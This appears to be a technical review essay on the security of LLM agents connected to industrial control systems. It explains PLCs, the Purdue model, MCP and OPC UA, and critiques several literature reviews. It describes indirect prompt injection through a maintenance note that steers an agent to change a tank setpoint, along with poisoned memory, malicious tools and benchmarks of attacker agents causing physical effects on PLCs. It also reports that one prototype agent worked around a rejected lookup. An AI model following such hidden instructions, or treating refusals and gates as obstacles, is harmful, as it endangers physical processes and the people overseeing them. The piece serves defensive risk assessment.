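# Security risks of LLM agents in industrial control systems and smart factories

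## Control systems, LLM agents and what changes when they meet

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of controllers, networks and supervisory software that runs a physical process such as bottling, oil refining or water treatment. It is one kind of operational technology (OT), which is any hardware or software that monitors or changes physical equipment, as opposed to the information technology (IT) of an office. A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is a program that repeatedly uses an LLM to interpret information about its situation and choose an action, then carries out that action through software tools.

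Researchers and manufacturers now connect these agents to factory software and plant data, and in some prototypes to the controllers that move machines. Most of the published work is at an early stage. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 publications, nearly all from 2024 and 2025, and classed 66 of the systems as laboratory prototypes or early validations. Only eight had reached the full system prototype stage or a later one, up to daily operation, though companies with working systems often have reasons not to publish.

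### From the sensor to the business office

Take a tank of liquid that has to stay at 70 °C. A sensor in the tank changes its electrical resistance as the liquid warms, and a transmitter filters and amplifies that small change into a standard signal, a step that IBM, in *What is operational technology (OT)?*, describes for plant sensors generally. The signal goes to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives actuators in a fixed, fast cycle. The PLC subtracts the reading from the setpoint, the target value it is trying to hold, and computes a correction from the difference, e. A common formula is proportional-integral-derivative control:

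output = K₁·e + K₂·(sum of e over time) + K₃·(rate of change of e)

Engineers tune the three constants to the process. The output goes to an actuator, here a motor on a steam valve. The valve opens a little, the liquid warms, and the next reading restarts the cycle. NIST, the US standards institute, gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes for such loops in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023).

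The PLC holds the liquid at whatever setpoint it is given. If someone changes the setpoint from 70 to 90, the PLC will bring the liquid to 90 with the same precision. Plants use this to nest control loops, with the output of one loop serving as the setpoint of another. Any person or program with permission to write setpoints is in effect an outer loop around the PLC.

Engineers usually describe a plant with the Purdue model, which divides it into levels from the physical process at level 0 to business systems at levels 4 and 5. The table follows the version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies.

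| Purdue level | Typical contents | For the tank | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Temperature sensor, steam valve | Source of training data |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | The PLC that holds 70 °C | Small predictive models, for example to spot anomalies |
| 2 | Supervisory software and operator screens for one line or cell | The screen where an operator changes the setpoint | Early warning of equipment faults |
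| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the historian and production management | Months of temperature records, today's batch order | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Customer orders, purchasing, costs | LLMs and agents for business workflows, joint analysis of IT and OT data |

The supervisory software at level 2 is often a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which operators use to monitor and command many controllers. In a NIST example, a control centre collects readings from its field devices every 5 or 60 seconds and sends back new setpoints as required. At level 3, the historian stores past measurements, alarms and events, while a manufacturing execution system connects the production plan to the production lines.

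According to CISA, predictive machine learning typically sits at levels 0 to 3, and LLMs at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. An LLM agent with a route to a PLC breaks this pattern by connecting a component normally found among the office systems to the plant's equipment.

Hazardous processes also have a safety instrumented system, which is separate equipment with its own sensors, logic and actuators. It brings the process to a safe state when the process passes a limit, whatever the main controller does. On the tank, it might cut the steam at 95 °C. NIST notes that these systems traditionally had no connection to the rest of the plant, but that some modern ones exchange data with the main control system.

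### Why plants change slowly

An office IT department worries mainly about keeping data confidential and intact. In OT, NIST puts human safety first and protection of the process second, and rules out any security measure that impairs safety. It also warns that even momentary downtime may be unacceptable. Restarting a frozen computer, the usual office remedy, can interrupt production. Plants plan outages days or weeks ahead. Both the vendor and the plant need to test a software update thoroughly before installing it, and the owner may have to revalidate the system afterwards.

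NIST puts the working life of OT at 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, compared with three to five years for ordinary IT. Owners also extend existing systems far more often than they design new ones, so hardware from different decades ends up on the same network. Some of the older devices lack the memory and computing power for encryption, and some run operating systems that vendors no longer patch.

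Their communication protocols come from the same period. Early control networks were isolated and used specialised hardware, so anyone who could reach one was presumably supposed to be there, and designers had little reason to make a controller check who was sending it commands. Ethernet, internet protocols and remote access have since removed much of that isolation, but many of the old protocols remain. CISA said in February 2026 guidance, quoted by the government technology news site MeriTalk, that many owners still use protocols without basic authentication or integrity checks. An attacker on such a network can impersonate a device or alter messages sent to one. CISA's *Secure by Demand*, a guide for buyers of OT products, lists limited logging and insecure default passwords among the other common weaknesses.

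Secure versions of these protocols have existed for more than twenty years, but few plants use them. CISA interviewed owners and operators to learn why, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026). Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* lists cost and the fear of losing availability as major obstacles. As a compromise, some owners keep the old protocol and add a gateway that authenticates traffic between parts of the network, but traffic outside the gateway's coverage stays unprotected.

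A PLC that uses an unauthenticated protocol cannot distinguish an agent's commands from those of an operator or an intruder, so any check on the agent has to happen before its commands reach the PLC.

### The agent loop

An LLM on its own only produces text, so an agent also needs a program that acts on that text. The program sends the model a prompt with the goal, the relevant material and a list of available tools. The model replies with either an answer or a tool call, a structured request to run a function such as reading a sensor or changing a value. If the model requests a tool, the program runs the function, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the program stops the process. Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems*, call this an observe-reason-act loop and note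 that agents often have a memory as well.

Suppose an engineer asks why a tank overheated last night. The model requests the temperature record from the historian and finds a jump at 2:10. It then requests the alarm log and a page of the valve manual, concludes that the valve probably stuck, and recommends an inspection. If it had also been given a tool for changing setpoints, it could have lowered the setpoint. The loop works the same way for tools that read and tools that write, so the distinction matters only if engineers enforce it in the program around the model or in the systems it connects to.

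This loop is slow by plant standards. Hatami and colleagues mention an electricity grid protection relay with a 4-millisecond cycle, while a model's reply often takes seconds. CISA also warns that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of OT. An LLM agent is therefore a poor substitute for a PLC. It is better suited to a layer above the PLC, where it can change the PLC's targets.

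Much of the connection between LLM agents and industrial equipment relies on two standards. One is OPC UA, which is widely used in industry and lets software read data from machines and call their functions. A machine's OPC UA server presents its readings, settings and functions in a structure that other vendors' software can browse, so a client can find a tank's temperature without custom code for that model of tank.

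The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets LLM agents discover and call external tools. An MCP server describes each tool and then exchanges structured messages with the program that runs the model. If an engineer puts an MCP server in front of a machine's OPC UA server, the machine's functions can appear in the model's list of tools alongside the historian and the valve manual.

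### Older software agents

Factory automation used agents long before it used LLMs. Henkel and colleagues describe conventional agents as following rules or optimisation methods and communicating under predefined protocols. One such protocol, the Contract Net Protocol, dates from 1980 and works like a tender: an agent for a workpiece announces a drilling job, agents for the machines bid, and the workpiece's agent awards the job to the best bidder. The messages have fixed types and fields. Because a machine agent of this sort cannot read a maintenance memo, nothing in a memo can change its behaviour, which is a useful security property that required no deliberate design.

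Henkel and colleagues propose a working definition that separates the new industrial agents from older ones and from chatbots. A new agent is an "encapsulated hardware or software entity" in an industrial setting that can act autonomously to meet the objectives its designers specified. It also uses a foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose model such as an LLM, as a central component for interpreting context, making decisions, and selecting and executing actions. A system that only generates text does not qualify. They concede that some cases are borderline, such as a chat interface that retrieves documents for an operator.

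They also compared their 88 publications with an earlier review of 145 publications on industrial agents and digital twins (software replicas of equipment). Planning fell from 35.6% of the recorded purposes to 6.5%, and scheduling from 15.3% to 4.8%. User assistance, absent from the earlier review, accounted for 30.9%. Negotiation between agents has become rare, appearing in three of the 88 systems. The two collections differ in scope, so not all of this shift is due to LLMs, but it fits what the models are good at. The usual industrial LLM agent advises a person, but the reviewers still recorded control as a purpose in 23 of the 88 publications.

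### What the agent brings into the plant

A PLC's program processes a temperature reading as a number, and the reading does not become part of the program. An LLM has no such separation, because it receives the engineer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the alarm log as one run of text. Telephone networks once had a similar flaw, because they carried control signals on the same line as the voice and a caller could whistle commands to the exchange. Schneier (2024) writes in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* that a redesign in the 1980s fixed this by giving commands a separate channel.

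LLMs may have no equivalent fix. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that databases can guarantee that input never runs as an instruction, whereas an LLM only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. He argues that training and careful marking of data reduce the risk but may never remove it. This weakness makes indirect prompt injection possible, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The result can be a hijacked agent, which is a legitimate agent whose actions an attacker steers. In false data injection, which long predates LLMs, an attacker gives no instructions but alters measurements so that whoever relies on them misjudges the process.

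Testing an LLM agent also gives less assurance than testing a PLC program. A PLC program produces the same output whenever its inputs and internal state are the same, so engineers can rely on a case they checked before start-up. An LLM assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software usually picks one partly at random, a feature that CISA says engineers build in deliberately. Even when the randomness is turned down, small changes in wording, order or format can change the answer. Henkel and colleagues found that developers report both problems, along with numerical errors and plans that software cannot execute.

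Testing gives an estimate of an agent's failure rate, and only for the situations tested. If an agent handles the same situation correctly in 50 independent runs, its true failure rate in that situation could still be nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

A bad tool call in a plant can move equipment, whereas one in an office may delete a file that a backup may restore. David C's rule for any system that calls tools based on a model's output is to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. The severity of that worst case depends on the agent's authority grade: whether it may only read, may advise, may trigger an approved routine (a fixed, pre-tested sequence of steps that it cannot alter), or may write to equipment directly. According to CISA's guide, LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

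The safety instrumented system covers only part of this. It acts when the process passes a limit that engineers set beforehand, which for the tank was 95 °C. If an agent changes the setpoint from 70 °C to 78 °C, the PLC will accurately hold the tank at 78 °C, which may spoil every batch while staying well below that limit.

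## How far the published reviews can be relied on

An engineer would normally start with a literature review to find out whether an attacker could use an LLM agent to move the tank from 70 °C to 78 °C. *Investigation of Cybersecurity Bottlenecks of AI Agents in Industrial Automation* (Shrestha, Banda and colleagues, 2025) is the review closest to the subject. It gives a reasonable list of concerns, but some of its evidence is about agents with no language model, and readers cannot always trace a claim to a study that supports it. Four reviews from 2026 have better evidence on parts of the question.

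### From 339 records to 46 papers

Shrestha and colleagues followed PRISMA, a procedure for systematic reviews in which authors state how many papers they dropped at each stage and why. Their search of four databases returned 339 records: 213 from SpringerLink, 64 from the ACM Digital Library, 53 from Scopus and 9 from Academic Search Premier. They removed duplicates, irrelevant records and 34 others for reasons they do not specify, which left 224. Screening by title, abstract and other criteria removed 163 more. They then dropped 15 of the remaining 61, mostly because these had no direct link to industry. Two authors independently coded each of the final 46 papers and settled disagreements by discussion.

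Each search result had to match a security term, a threat term, an agent term and an industry term. The agent terms were "Agentic AI", "LLM", "AI Agent" and "Multi-Agent". Control theorists have long used "multi-agent" for groups of drones, generators or robots that each use a formula to adjust their own state in response to signals from their neighbours, so a search for that term will find many papers in which no agent reads or writes text.

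The search used the industry terms "Industrial Automation", "Smart Factory", "Smart Manufacturing" and "Robot", with variant endings. It did not include SCADA, PLC or industrial control system, so it could have missed a paper about an LLM agent that programs PLCs.

### Four groups of findings

Shrestha and colleagues group prompt injection with adversarial inputs, which an attacker crafts to make a model err. In their example, an agent that orders stock may order too much or send deliveries to the wrong place if someone alters its prompt. Falsified sensor data could also make a fault look like normal operation, or normal operation look like a fault.

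They use "unpredictable behaviour" to cover agents whose decisions drift as conditions change and whose reasoning is opaque, so operators cannot check it or find the cause of a bad decision. They also include poisoned training data, since a model may learn a hidden fault that shows only later.

Denial of service covers flooding, jamming and delay. Lost or late messages can stop agents that coordinate over a network from agreeing on what to do. A factory operator may divide one physical 5G network into several virtual ones. If these are poorly isolated, an attack on one can disrupt agents on the others.

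The remaining group of risks consists of a larger attack surface and exposed data. Plants have gained outside connections that an intruder could use, and an agent with direct access to a database adds another way in. Sensor messages and operating logs are sensitive too, because a competitor could learn production secrets from them.

### Tracing the claims to their sources

All of this is plausible, and some of it follows from how LLMs work, but the evidence cited is weak, above all for prompt injection. The review cites four studies as identifying it as a common risk. One is a 2008 paper on leader-following control in multi-agent networks, and another is a 2013 preprint on the best way to jam a noisy channel. Both are older than LLMs, so neither can have found prompt injection in an LLM agent. The review's own criteria also exclude anything published before 2015.

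A third source, from 2022, is an overview of how networked agents reach consensus under attack. The last does involve LLMs, but its title concerns answering questions about tables. Shrestha and colleagues describe it as a study of two physical systems, one of them malicious, that try to synchronise. The reference numbers may have shifted during editing, but a reader who looks up the citations will not find support for the claim. The authors also ran their own simulation but report no result from it for prompt injection.

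Some of the review's numbers also conflict. The authors say in one sentence both that 4 papers had a strong focus on agentic AI and that 20 did. The categories in that sentence add up to 47 papers, although it begins with 45 and the review included 46. Even if 20 is right, fewer than half of the papers focus strongly on the review's subject. By the authors' percentages, two of the 46 do not discuss cybersecurity at all, so they should have been excluded.

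The review also gives three different lists of databases. One includes IEEE Xplore and ScienceDirect, and another adds the preprint server arXiv, even though the exclusion criteria rule out work without peer review. The list of four databases is probably the correct one, since its counts add up to 339 and it appears again in the discussion of limitations. The review also gives the period covered as 2015 to 2025 in one place, the previous five years in another, and 2014 to 2025 in a third. A systematic review is worth more than an essay largely because other people can repeat the search, but these inconsistencies mean that nobody could repeat this one with confidence.

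Because of these faults, the number of studies cited for a threat is a poor measure of how well established it is, though the four groups may still be correct.

### What the 2026 reviews add

*Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest evidence from industry. It covers 101 peer-reviewed papers published since 2017, and four reviewers assessed each one independently. The review includes only open-access papers, so it leaves out work behind a paywall.

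Part of the survey covers attacks on the AI models themselves, which it divides by stage. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the data or updates used to train a model. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the inputs to a trained model. In an extraction attack, the attacker queries or observes a model to copy it or to find out what data it was trained on.

Several of these studies involved physical objects. Okada and Mitsunaga used transparent stickers to fool image recognition for industrial automation. Jia and colleagues tested adversarial patches on collaborative robots, which work beside people. These patches are stickers or printed patterns that make a vision model err. Other researchers attacked models through sensor data. Kravchik and colleagues, for example, slowly manipulated the readings that a plant's anomaly detector used to retrain itself.

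Few of the models in the survey resemble an LLM. Kim and colleagues counted 42 uses of convolutional networks, which mostly process images, and 25 of long short-term memory networks, which suit time series. Transformers, the architecture behind LLMs, appeared five times. The survey's search terms included neither LLMs nor agents. Its 40 public datasets include recordings from water-treatment systems, but also general image collections such as MNIST and ImageNet, so an attack on "industrial AI" did not always involve industrial data.

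*Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) traces how a weakness leads to an attack and then to wider side effects, which may create new weaknesses. Its evidence includes the Stuxnet worm, which manipulated PLCs and destroyed uranium centrifuges; the Triton malware, which attacked safety instrumented systems; and the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which disrupted fuel supplies on the US East Coast. These incidents are good evidence of what can happen once an attacker is inside a plant, but none involved an LLM agent, so they cannot show how easily an attacker could get in through one.

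Hatami and colleagues deal directly with AI agents in physical systems, focusing on forged content and MCP. In one of their examples, a malicious update in 2025 made an MCP server secretly copy every email it processed to the attacker. That incident happened in office software, but an MCP server connected to a machine could receive a malicious update in the same way.

The reviews also explain why a defence that works elsewhere may not fit a plant. The mains supply leaves a faint hum in audio and video recordings, and investigators can use the hum's frequency to check when and where someone made a recording. This check could help verify an operator's spoken command, but it needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal, which is too long for a control loop that runs in milliseconds.

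*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful account of tests on LLM agents. It reviews 66 studies of agent security in general, sorts the threats into 32 families, and separately examines which threats researchers had tested.

### Grading the evidence

The table sorts the evidence in these five reviews into four grades. "Industrial equipment" means a test or a documented incident on real industrial machinery. "Simulation" includes simulated processes, recorded plant data and laboratory computers. "Office software" means evidence carried over from ordinary IT or internet systems. "Argued only" means the authors give reasons, or cite other people's, without a relevant test. A dash means a review has no grade for that threat, though it may still cover it.

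| Threat | Shrestha and colleagues | Hatami and colleagues | Chigullapally and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Baek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in text that the agent reads | Argued only | Office software | – | – | Office software |
| False measurements or doctored images | Simulation | – | – | Industrial equipment (robot vision); simulation (sensor data) | Argued only |
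| Poisoned training data or memory | Argued only | – | – | Simulation | Office software |
| Malicious or compromised tools | Argued only | Office software | – | – | Office software |
| Flooding, jamming and delay | Simulation | – | Office software | – | Office software |
| Theft of data or of the model | Argued only | – | – | Simulation | Office software |
| Old equipment exposed by new connections | Argued only | – | Industrial equipment (past incidents) | – | – |
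| Unpredictable or unsafe actions | Argued only | – | – | – | Simulation |
| Operators misled or bypassed | Argued only | – | – | – | Argued only |

No entry combines an LLM agent with industrial equipment. In the robot tests, the attacks targeted image recognition, and the past incidents involved conventional malware. The office tests used real LLM agents, but the attacks targeted tools for tasks like email and bank transfers. Anyone who assesses an agent for a plant therefore has to infer the risks from this separate evidence, and the inference is stronger for some threats than for others.

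Tests on office assistants are fairly good evidence that hidden instructions threaten factory agents, because the weakness is in the LLM and both may use the same one. If an attack on an office assistant succeeds, there is strong reason to expect that some attack on the factory agent will too. Such tests are a poor guide to how often attacks will succeed, because the factory agent reads different documents and has different tools. They are almost no help in estimating the damage, which depends on the agent's authority grade and the plant's own safety limits.

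The control-theory papers are somewhat useful on jamming and delay, because lost or late messages affect any kind of agent. But the agents in those papers respond to missing data using a formula that engineers can analyse. An LLM might stop, ask again or assume a value, and nobody can predict which from a consensus theorem.

Results from a simulator may not hold in a real factory. Chigullapally and colleagues give the example of a robotic arm that performs perfectly in simulation and then misjudges its grip on the factory floor. Their example concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, but the same doubt applies to attacks and defences tested only in a simulator.

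Agreement between reviews is also weaker evidence than it looks. Shrestha et al. and Baek et al. both cite the same earlier survey, *AI Agents Under Threat* by Deng et al., for a range of threats. For manipulated sensors, Baek et al. cite only that survey and one other. Surveys can repeat a threat in this way without anyone testing it. These five reviews also don't cover the whole field, since Baek et al. compare their work with four other academic surveys of agent security.

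### What a successful attack means

From the 66 studies in their review, Baek and colleagues picked out 22 that ran a concrete attack on an LLM agent and released at least some of the code, prompts, data or scripts. Sixteen tested single agents and six tested groups of agents. Only seven of the 22 tested a defence. The test settings included web pages, office tools, cloud services and agent memories, and none was labelled as industrial.

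The requirement for public material may partly explain that absence. If a company tested an agent in its own plant and kept the details private, the study would not qualify for the review. Baek and colleagues say that their counts describe the studies they selected and do not prove that a kind of research is missing from the field.

They also examined 11 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The large ones include MCPTox, with 1,348 malicious cases built on 45 live MCP servers and 353 real tools, and a public competition that produced 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. AgentDojo has 629 security cases in settings such as email, banking and travel. SafeAgentBench is the closest to a factory setting, with 750 tasks for agents that act in a simulated physical environment. Ten of the 11 benchmarks test single agents. Ten of the 11 also come from the 22 studies, so the benchmarks and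 the studies are largely the same evidence.

Most of this work reports an attack success rate, but researchers disagree about what counts as success. Baek and colleagues propose three levels of success. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction to raise a tank's setpoint to 78 °C inside a maintenance note.

- Model compromise: the LLM's reply changes, for example because it now describes 78 °C as the correct temperature.
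- Agent compromise: the agent's goal, plan or chosen action changes. Here it would request the tool call that writes the new setpoint.
- System impact: something outside the agent verifiably changes. The PLC receives 78 °C and heats the tank.

A permission check could stop the attack between the second level and the third. A study that counts altered replies might then report a success rate of 60% for an agent that never moved a valve. Conversely, an agent with a low rate may still be unacceptable if each success reaches the equipment.

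Researchers who measure different things can reach opposite conclusions. In one study, He and colleagues intercepted and altered messages between agents, and found that agents arranged in a chain were especially vulnerable. Liu and colleagues measured how much personal data one agent could extract from another, and found that chains were generally among the arrangements that leaked least. Baek and colleagues see no contradiction, because the attackers in the two studies had different powers and aims. A factory designer who read only one of the studies could easily draw the wrong general rule about chains.

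A test that ends after one task also can't show whether an attack would have lasted into the next shift. The AgentLAB benchmark addresses this for poisoned memory by having the attacker plant a false memory before the later task in which the agent retrieves it. Baek and colleagues warn that immediate success does not by itself establish a lasting compromise, and they found less work on attacks that persist between sessions. An agent that runs for months beside a production line would be exposed to such attacks.

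Repeating any of these tests requires more than the prompt and the model's name, because the same prompt can lead to different actions if the agent's memory or a tool's reply has changed. Baek and colleagues therefore ask researchers to record model and tool versions, permissions, starting memory, the state of the environment and a full trace of the agent's actions. In a plant, the state of the environment would include the process itself, since an agent may react differently to the same alarm during start-up and in steady production.

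### Which research gaps recur

Shrestha and colleagues name five gaps:

1. too few tests in real industrial environments;
2. no integrated systems that combine detection, prevention and response;
3. little study of whether machine-learning detectors withstand an attacker who tries to fool them;
4. limited use of security standards in the way agents operate;
5. neglect of human operators in most technical models.

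This list appears in their discussion of related work, with one citation for each item. They do not derive it from a count of the 46 papers, so it needs checking against the other reviews.

The lack of tests in plants is the gap that recurs most clearly in the reviews. Baek and colleagues name industrial control among the physical settings that need evaluation, and ask what safeguards an agent needs when its actions are irreversible or safety-critical. Hatami and colleagues complain that designers have no systematic way to turn the research into defences for a particular site. There may also be few places to run a test, since most of the industrial agents that Henkel and colleagues reviewed were still at an early stage.

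Detection without a response is another shared concern. Hatami and colleagues argue that detection alone cannot secure AI in physical systems, partly because it may be too slow and false alarms are expensive. Baek and colleagues ask how to respond once someone discovers a compromise, for example by withdrawing the agent's credentials, restoring its memory to an earlier state and returning the equipment to a safe state. They note that recovery is especially hard once the agent has changed something outside itself. In a factory, for example, restoring the agent's memory would not repair a batch it had overheated.

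The reviews disagree about attacks against detectors. Kim and colleagues describe 20 studies of evasion alone, many of them aimed at industrial intrusion detectors, fault detectors and similar models, so Shrestha and colleagues overstate the research gap for conventional machine learning. The gap remains wide for LLM agents, since only seven of the 22 studies that Baek and colleagues selected tested any defence. Baek and colleagues also found little testing against attackers who adapt to the defence they face, as a determined intruder would.

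The complaint about standards is the hardest to confirm. Shrestha and colleagues found that several papers mention IEC 62351, on the security of power-system communications, and ISA 99, on industrial automation, but seldom show how to apply them to an agent. Baek and colleagues do not include industrial standards in their 13 open questions, as might be expected in a survey of agents in general. How often researchers use the existing standards does not show whether those standards would be enough.

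Several reviews raise different concerns about human operators. Shrestha and colleagues object that technical models leave people out. Hatami and colleagues warn that a convincing forgery could persuade a person to authorise an unsafe action. Baek and colleagues ask when human approval reduces risk, since a supervisor may trust the agent too readily, tire of repeated requests or lack the information to judge them.

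An attack in Kim's survey illustrates the last of these problems. Chen and colleagues altered the measurement curves that feed soft sensors, models that estimate quantities no instrument measures directly. They shaped the false curves to deceive human operators as well. Human approval of an agent's proposal adds little protection if the approver sees only the same false curve as the agent.

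## Deciding where the agent connects and what it may change

How well an operator's approval protects a plant depends on what the agent can reach. The first practical step in assessing an agent is therefore to map every path from it to the equipment. A path is any chain of steps through which the agent's output can change what a machine does. It can be as short as a tool call that writes a value to a PLC, or it can run through people, as when the agent drafts a work order that a technician carries out two days later.

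A network diagram is a useful start, but it will miss some of these paths because it shows only which computers can exchange data. For example, it won't show that a planner pastes the agent's figures into a spreadsheet that another program reads every night.

### The example plant

In a more detailed version of the heated tank example, the tank has a mixer and makes several products, so its normal setpoint ranges from 60 to 80 °C, depending on the recipe. The safety instrumented system still cuts the steam at 95 °C. Before each batch, an LLM agent reads the historian and the maintenance notes and proposes a setpoint. An operator sees the proposal on a screen and, if it looks right, types the value into the supervisory software.

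| Type | Connection | What passes along it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Historian | Past temperatures, valve positions and alarms |
| Input | Maintenance notes | Free text from technicians and contractors |
| Input | Production management system | Today's product and its recipe |
| Input | Instructions, tool descriptions and memory | Text that the model reads on every run |
| Output | Proposal screen | A setpoint and the agent's reason for it |
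| Output | Batch log | A summary that the agent saves after each batch |
| Indirect path | The operator | The proposed value, typed in by hand |
| Indirect path | Later readers of the batch log | Old summaries, which may shape the agent's next proposal or a technician's next repair |
| Indirect path | The agent's historian account | Altered records, if the account can write as well as read |
| Indirect path | The computer that hosts the agent | Anything at all, if that computer can also reach the supervisory software |

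This agent nominally has no connection to the PLC, but in practice the operator connects the two. The last two rows are easier to overlook because they depend on how someone set up an account or a server rather than on the agent's purpose.

The variety of recipes also makes a bad proposal harder to spot. If a hijacked agent proposes 78 °C for a 70 °C recipe, the value is within the normal range and below the safety trip, so only someone who compares it with the recipe would notice.

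### Four authority grades

Once the map exists, the next decision is how much the agent may do along each path. Four grades cover most cases:

1. Read only: the agent finds and presents information, such as when the steam valve last moved.
2. Advise: the agent recommends a particular action, and a person decides whether to carry it out.
3. Trigger an approved routine: the agent may start a pre-tested sequence, such as a cleaning cycle, but not alter it.
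4. Write directly: the agent chooses a value or a piece of code and sends it to the equipment.

Neither of the first two grades lets the agent write to the equipment. They differ in what people do with the agent's output. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), which proposes five levels of allowed autonomy for agents in general, notes that even when an agent is limited to decision support, its errors can still influence human decisions.

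*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that manage IT services, grades a system by the strongest action it takes without a new human decision. A better model does not by itself raise the grade. An agent that chooses its own diagnostic queries is more capable than one that follows a script, but that does not give it authority to write.

For an engineer who has to check a real configuration, the most useful definition comes from a survey of agents that run computer networks, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026). It treats each level as three lists:

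authority = (tools that read, tools that write, gates)

Gates are checks that the agent cannot bypass, such as a human approval or a rule about permitted values. For the tank agent, the first list contains the historian, the notes and the recipe. The second list should contain only the tool that saves the batch log. If it also contains a tool that changes setpoints, the agent is no longer just an adviser, even if its documentation describes it as one.

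Some designs are hard to classify. In one common arrangement, the agent prepares a command, the operator clicks "approve", and the agent's program sends it. The program already has write credentials, so the agent is limited to advising only if the approval step cannot be bypassed. Until someone has tested that, it is safer to classify the agent as a direct writer. Similarly, "heat to 70 °C and hold for an hour" is a fixed routine, but "heat to the temperature I give you" lets the agent choose the setpoint.

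The decision should also depend on whether people can undo the agent's actions. *Separating Capability from Permission* contrasts a coding agent that saves its changes to a repository, where people can undo them, with an agent that generates and executes commands for an industrial chemical process. The tank belongs with the chemical process because operators can't restore a batch that heating has spoiled.

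### What an attacker gains from each use

The table places four typical uses on the Purdue levels. All of them reach at least one level below the business networks where CISA normally expects to find LLMs.

| Use | Usual place | Usual grade | What an attacker gains by steering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance adviser | Level 3, with access to the historian and manuals | Advise | A false all-clear for a failing part, or a needless shutdown, if a technician believes it |
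| Scheduling agent | Levels 3 and 4, between customer orders and production | Approved routine, such as releasing a batch | A say in what the plant makes and when, which can mean late orders, wasted material or idle lines |
| Engineering assistant that edits PLC code | Engineering computers at level 2 or 3, with code that runs at level 1 | Advise if an engineer reviews and loads the code, otherwise direct write | A change to the control logic itself |
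| Agent that changes setpoints | Level 2 or 3, with effects at levels 1 and 0 | Direct write | Control of the process within whatever limits other equipment enforces |

The engineering assistant probably deserves the most caution of the four agents, even though it feels like an office tool because it edits text, often far from the running process. Altered PLC code keeps running until someone finds it, whereas an attacker's influence over a setpoint agent ends once someone disconnects the agent and restores the setpoint. The harm from a scheduling agent is mostly commercial, unless the order of batches matters for safety, for example because the residue of one product reacts with the next.

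Read-only agents are also worth attacking. *PLCBench* (2026) tested whether autonomous LLM agents acting as attackers could turn access to a PLC into physical effects. Once an agent had written to a value that mattered to the process, it caused a physical effect in 44.2% of cases with sparse process data and 64.0% with detailed data. A maintenance adviser that reveals how the tank behaves could therefore help an intruder who has found another way to write to the PLC. *PLCBench* recommends keeping access to detailed monitoring data separate from permission to write.

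### Machine functions as tools

Published prototypes show how developers build these connections and how much they consider security. In *Beyond Formal Semantics for Capabilities and Skills*, Vieira da Silva, Köcher and Gehlhoff (2025) gave an LLM three functions as MCP tools. One looked up the right spindle speed for a drill, another drilled a workpiece on a real laboratory production system through OPC UA, and the third sent a mobile robot to carry the part to its next station. A user described the job in plain language to Claude Desktop, a general-purpose assistant, and the model chose which tools to call and in what order.

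The agent completed all four test scenarios. In one, the lookup rejected the material "stainless steel", and the model retried with "stainless", which worked. The retry was helpful, but it also shows that an agent may treat a refusal as a problem to get around.

The prototype's code can enforce a limit on one function, such as the maximum drill diameter, by returning an error. A rule that links several functions, such as a requirement that one run only after another, exists only as a description for the model to interpret. An attacker who persuades the model to ignore that description bypasses the rule without needing to exploit a weakness in MCP itself. The machine's own control logic remains in place. The paper describes itself as work in progress and does not discuss attackers, authentication or permissions.

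In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026) from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich extended the idea to a small simulated factory that assembles wooden blocks on plates. The simulation was modelled on a real demonstration line. Each module, such as assembly or inspection, had its own MCP server that exposed the module's OPC UA functions. The researchers compared three ways to organise the agents over nine tasks, with ten runs of each. A single agent and a group of equal agents each solved the task in 93% of runs, while a coordinator with a specialist agent for each module did so in 87%.

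Two of their design choices help security, though neither has that purpose. Only the MCP server knows the machine's network address, so the model cannot reveal it. Before each call to the model, a separate program also removes any tool that could not physically work at that moment, such as plate inspection when the plate is not yet in the module. A hijacked agent would therefore have fewer tools to misuse, but it could still take any harmful action that the remaining tools allow.

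Another choice that weakens security is that messages between the equal agents arrive in the same form as a user's request, with a label for the sender. An attacker who controlled one agent could presumably use it to instruct its neighbours. The paper does not discuss authentication or attackers. It does suggest an alternative that would make the agents advisers instead of letting them make changes directly. They would write a production program, test it in simulation and give it to an engineer for approval.

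### Spoken and typed commands

*Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that lets operators talk to machines instead of tapping through menus. The agent has three tools, which read an OPC UA variable, overwrite it, or adjust it by an amount or a percentage. On a Siemens PLC with four test variables, five models each received 50 typed commands and carried out 45 to 49 correctly. The most common mistake was dropping a minus sign, so an order to reduce the motor speed by 10 raised it by 10.

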